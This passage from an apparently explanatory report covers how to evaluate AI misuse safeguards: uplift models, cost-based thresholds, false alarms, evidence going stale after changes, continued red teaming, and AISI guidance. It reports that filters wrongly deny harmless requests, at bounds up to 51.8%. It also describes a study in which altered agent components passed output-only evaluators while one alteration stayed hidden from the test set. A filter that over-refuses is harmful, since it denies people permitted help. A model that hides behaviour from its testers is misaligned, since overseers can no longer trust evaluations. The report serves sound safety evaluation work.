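| Time needed to get past the filters | Measured by red teaming |
| Time lost to account bans | Measured, then adjusted by experts for illegal methods |
| Success with an unprotected model, and requests per day | Expert judgment, informed by capability tests |
| Success without AI | Expert judgment |
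| Number of attempts, attackers' persistence, damage per attack | Expert judgment |
| Whether the test requests represent the route to harm | Expert judgment |

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. The example covers only novices with less than $30,000 and leaves out governments and well-funded groups. They also concede that the approach is hard to justify when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, the situation thezvi worries about.

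Doubts also add up in a long argument. The example has eleven claims at its lowest level. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only 57% sure that all eleven are true. If even one is false, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, though the system may still be safe.

The claim that safeguards will stay in place looks like one of the weaker ones. The example safety case supports it with the developer's own commitments and the judgment that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove them. But an internal setting left Anthropic's filters off for eleven months on its contractor traffic. A real safety case would need evidence from the live service, such as results from planted test requests on every route.

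Despite its weaknesses, the format has a practical advantage over a list of test results because critics can change its assumptions. Someone who thinks 40 people a year would attempt an attack can enter that number and see whether the decision changes.

### How costs set the standard of proof

A developer without an uplift model still has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Kaur derives the standard from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let the loss ratio L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice if

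chance of unsafe × L ≤ chance of safe

In other words, the odds that the system is unsafe must be no higher than 1/L. The odds after a clean result are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the highest acceptable likelihood ratio is

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts at even odds. The threshold is then 0.01, so the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. The table applies the rule to clean tests and gives the approximate number of independent harmful items needed when a miss rate of 0.1% is worrying and 0.05% is acceptable.

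| Loss ratio | 10% prior chance of unsafe | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 4,600 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 4,800 | 9,200 | 13,600 |
| 1,000 | 9,400 | 13,800 | 18,200 |

Each tenfold increase in the loss ratio adds about 4,600 test items, while making the worrying miss rate ten times lower multiplies every number in the table by about ten. People who disagree about how bad a wrong release would be may therefore need similar amounts of testing, but people who disagree about which miss rate is acceptable will need different amounts.

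With a loss ratio of 100, the rule requires no test at all from a developer who starts out 99.5% sure that the filter is safe, because the prior odds that it's unsafe are already below 1/100. So the developer shouldn't choose the prior alone, and whoever chooses it should do so before the test.

Likelihood ratios from different tests can be multiplied, with the same caution as miss rates. A test set with no recorded misses and a red-team campaign that failed to beat the filter, each with a ratio of 0.1, together reach Kaur's threshold of 0.01 if the two results are independent for a filter of given quality. If both tests rely on a judge that overlooks the same kind of harmful answer, the second result adds much less.

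### The cost of false alarms

Kaur's rule covers only two choices, release and delay. A developer can also release the system with a stricter filter, but this burdens the people whose harmless requests it blocks. The uplift model does not include this burden, so a filter that blocked every request would get a perfect result.

Karne's test of the OpenAI guard model at two thresholds illustrates the trade-off between missed harmful messages and false alarms. On a service with 10 million messages a week, 100 of them harmful, switching to the lower threshold would catch about 11 more harmful messages and block about 80,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 7,400 false alarms for each extra catch. If one message in 100 were harmful, the ratio would be about seven to one. In the first case, the lower threshold makes sense only if one miss does more damage than 7,400 false alarms, which is plausible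 for help with a biological weapon but clearly not for an insult.

The harm claim has to account for false alarms that make attacks more likely. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell argues that developers have concentrated on whether models help attackers and mostly ignored what happens when safeguards refuse the people defending computer systems. If a blocked defender leaves a vulnerability open, the false alarm has increased the risk of an attack.

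A developer should therefore limit false alarms as well as misses. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* set the false-alarm limit at 20% of the harmless requests in its test. On new tasks, the two systems could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the upper bounds on the share of harmless requests denied were 51.8% and 40.9%. A measure that only compares how a system treats the two groups would not have shown these high bounds.

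### How long the evidence lasts

Test results describe the system as it was when it was tested. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) points out that a deployed AI agent also depends on its system prompt, tools, reference documents and supporting software, any of which can change after an evaluation. The researchers altered one component at a time and checked whether evaluators detected the change. Evaluators that examined only outputs passed altered systems, and language models used as judges passed more of them than simple rules did. One alteration never showed on the test set but could make every output outside it harmful.

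Comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from each component, caught the alterations. A developer can record them when testing a filter and compare them with those of the live system. A mismatch shows that the tested system is no longer the one in use, but not whether the difference matters. What the developer needs to test again depends on what changed:

| Change | What still holds | What to test again |
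|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Results for the old version, as background only | Misses, false alarms, red teaming |
| Stricter blocking threshold | Upper bound on misses | False alarms |
| New model behind the filter | Verdicts of filters that read only requests | Probes, answer checks, the assembled system, the damage from a miss |
| New attack technique | Results on the old requests | Red teaming, and misses on requests that use the technique |
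| New policy | Test items | Labels, then every rate that depends on them |
| New route for requests | Tests of the classifier alone | Planted requests on that route |

The row for a new model draws on Alotaibi and Ahmed's comparison of their two target models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Three of the five safeguards that could block a prompt had identical block rates on both models. The probes' block rates differed because probes read the model's internal activity. One probe blocked none of the attack's prompts on Vicuna and 49% on Llama 2.

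Retraining, as with Fable 5's cyber filter, is harder to handle because developers may want to do it constantly. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its filters every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks, so no version lasts long enough to be fully tested. They propose including the updates in the red-team exercise. The evidence then applies to the process of filtering and repair, and it holds only while the developer keeps making repairs at least as fast as it did during the exercise.

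New attackers can make the evidence obsolete even if the developer changes nothing. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for clean runs gives a rough estimate of how soon. After 1,000 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak, the chance of another 1,000 comparable hours without one is about 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. In Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in one week, and a popular product attracts far more people and stays available for months.

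For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want red teaming to continue after release, including searches for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. They checked this deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time for the other work involved in causing harm. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and they acknowledge that it would be much too long for a harm that takes only a few days to cause.

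### What guidance asks for

AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* sets out five steps, which the example safety case follows. The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must deal with, describes the safeguards, evaluates them, plans for changes after release, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the example, AISI asks what thresholds developers could set for a given level of risk. The example doesn't give a threshold, but uses T for whatever number the developer derives from the risk levels in its own safety framework.

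Those frameworks can also leave the question open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% for proof that its safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI's framework lists suitable evidence, including red teaming measured against the resources used, the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments, and the results of public bounties. But OpenAI did not commit to collecting any of it, and left an internal advisory group to judge what is sufficient at the time of each decision.
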